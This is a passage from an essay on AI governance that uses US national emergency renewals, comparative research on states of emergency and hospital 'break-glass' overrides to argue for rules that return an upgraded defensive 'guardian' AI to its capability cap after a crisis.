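Governments have much more experience of temporary growth than AI developers do. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government expanded in wars and depressions and then shrank, but remained larger than it would otherwise have been. US federal spending rose from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919, and stayed above $2.8 billion throughout the 1920s. Higher prices and interest on the war debt explain part of the difference, and it is hard to know how much government would have grown without the war. For a guardian, Higgs's argument is mainly a warning that debts, staff and new expectations build up around an emergency.

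The history of declared emergencies in the United States is more directly relevant to expiry rules. Little (2025), in *What Is a National Emergency, and How Often Do Presidents Declare Them?*, writes that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in effect. One of them, from the Korean War, had given presidents powers they later used in Vietnam. Congress ended all four with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which also made emergencies expire after a year unless the president renews them.

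Presidents have kept renewing them. Thirty emergencies were in effect in February 2019 (Aftergood, 2019, *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*). The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026, of which at least 47 were still in force. Many of these only support economic sanctions on particular foreigners, so the count exaggerates how much power presidents have gained. Some emergencies do end. Presidents have revoked dozens, and a resolution of Congress ended the one for Covid-19 in 2023.

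The oldest emergency still in force dates from November 1979, when Iranian revolutionaries were holding American hostages. Iran released them in January 1981. President Trump renewed the emergency in 2025, saying that relations with Iran had not yet returned to normal, Iran International reports. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center gave Little a plainer reason, "that's when we started the sanctions and we still want to do them." A guardian could stay above its cap for a similar reason, if people came to depend on its added capability for purposes other than the original threat.

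Official reasons for renewal can also be almost impossible to disprove. In September 2026, Trump renewed the emergency that followed the 11 September 2001 attacks on the grounds that "the terrorist threat continues" (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). A guardian's operators could similarly justify renewal every year by saying that the threat from hackers continues.

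Research across many countries is less detailed but covers more kinds of government. According to *State of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov and Voigt, nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, and half of the governments that had them declared an emergency during the pandemic. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) identified 115 of 853 declarations, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Violations were also more likely where a second chamber of the legislature had to approve the declaration. This may be partly because a stricter rule is easier to break, but it suggests that an extra approval step for a guardian could lead people to bypass the procedure.

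*Autocratization by Decree* (2020) examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode during a state of emergency. The states of emergency may not have caused all of the increase, since a serious crisis can weaken a democracy by itself, and leaders who already want more power have a reason to declare an emergency.

This evidence applies to the people who decide whether to return an AI system to its cap, since they would face much the same temptations as people in government. It doesn't show that the system itself will resist. Engineers can restore a model exactly from a stored file, which nobody can do with a government.

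### When exceptions become routine

Many hospitals allow smaller and more frequent exceptions by letting staff override the normal limits on patient records when they need information urgently, a practice known as "break-glass" access. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) analyzed the access logs of a hospital records system that relied heavily on such overrides and found the overrides "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions".

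Hospitals can log each override and review it later, but the volume makes this check impractical too. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian thesis, simulated the review work and concluded that a large hospital could not feasibly review all its overrides. Even reviewing a few percent would take a great deal of work.

Each override may be brief and reasonable, yet together they make the normal limit meaningless. The same could happen to a guardian whose alarms unlock a day of extra computing time, if a new extension began each time the last one expired. Hospital staff constantly need records that the rules didn't anticipate because care is unpredictable, whereas threats above a guardian's cap should be rare. The comparison therefore fits mild upgrades much better than a new model, and it fits best if the operators set the everyday cap too low.

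### Making return the default

Automatic expiry is the simplest remedy, but it does little if the person who benefits from an upgrade can renew it alone. If each yearly renewal has a 95% chance of going through, an upgrade has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. The American law shows how the other checks can fail. Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* reports that it has almost never done so. Congress could originally end an emergency by a simple majority of both chambers, but since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling it has needed two thirds of each chamber to overcome a presidential veto (Diamond 2026, *One Emergency After Another*).

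The proposed ARTICLE ONE Act would reverse the burden by ending each emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. A House committee approved it unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it. The guardian's rules could work the same way, with a much shorter period and, as Ackerman proposes, a larger majority required for each successive extension.

Someone also has to enforce the expiry date. According to the Brennan Center, a separate emergency over Iran, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, yet it is still listed as in force. Operators could make such a lapse harder to ignore by having the guardian's chips stop accepting the higher limit on a fixed date unless a quorum signs an extension. If the quorum couldn't meet, the lower limit might return in the middle of an attack, which is another reason to lower the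 guardian's ability gradually.

A new declaration can also get around an expiry date. When an emergency over Russian uranium lapsed in 2013, a newer one already protected the same property. The guardian's operators could address this by counting all days above the cap, whatever the stated reason. After 30 such days in a year, for example, they would have to fully review the cap before approving another mild upgrade, except against an attack that was already causing damage.

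To restore the old guardian by default, operators must prepare before the emergency. They need a secure copy of it, engineers who can still run the grid with it, and regular drills in switching back. They should also require the stronger guardian to write repairs that the old one can maintain. When it can't, the operators should record the exception and resolve it before the upgrade expires.

The operators should then decide the new cap afresh, after the old guardian is back on duty or, if restoring it is too dangerous, before the emergency system's permission runs out. The people who authorized the upgrade have an interest in showing that it was necessary, so they can give evidence but others should decide. The people deciding would compare a careful upgrade with the old cap plus the new repairs, and publish their estimate of how often such threats will come. If they choose a higher cap,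 engineers can take the roughly seven months that a careful upgrade needs.
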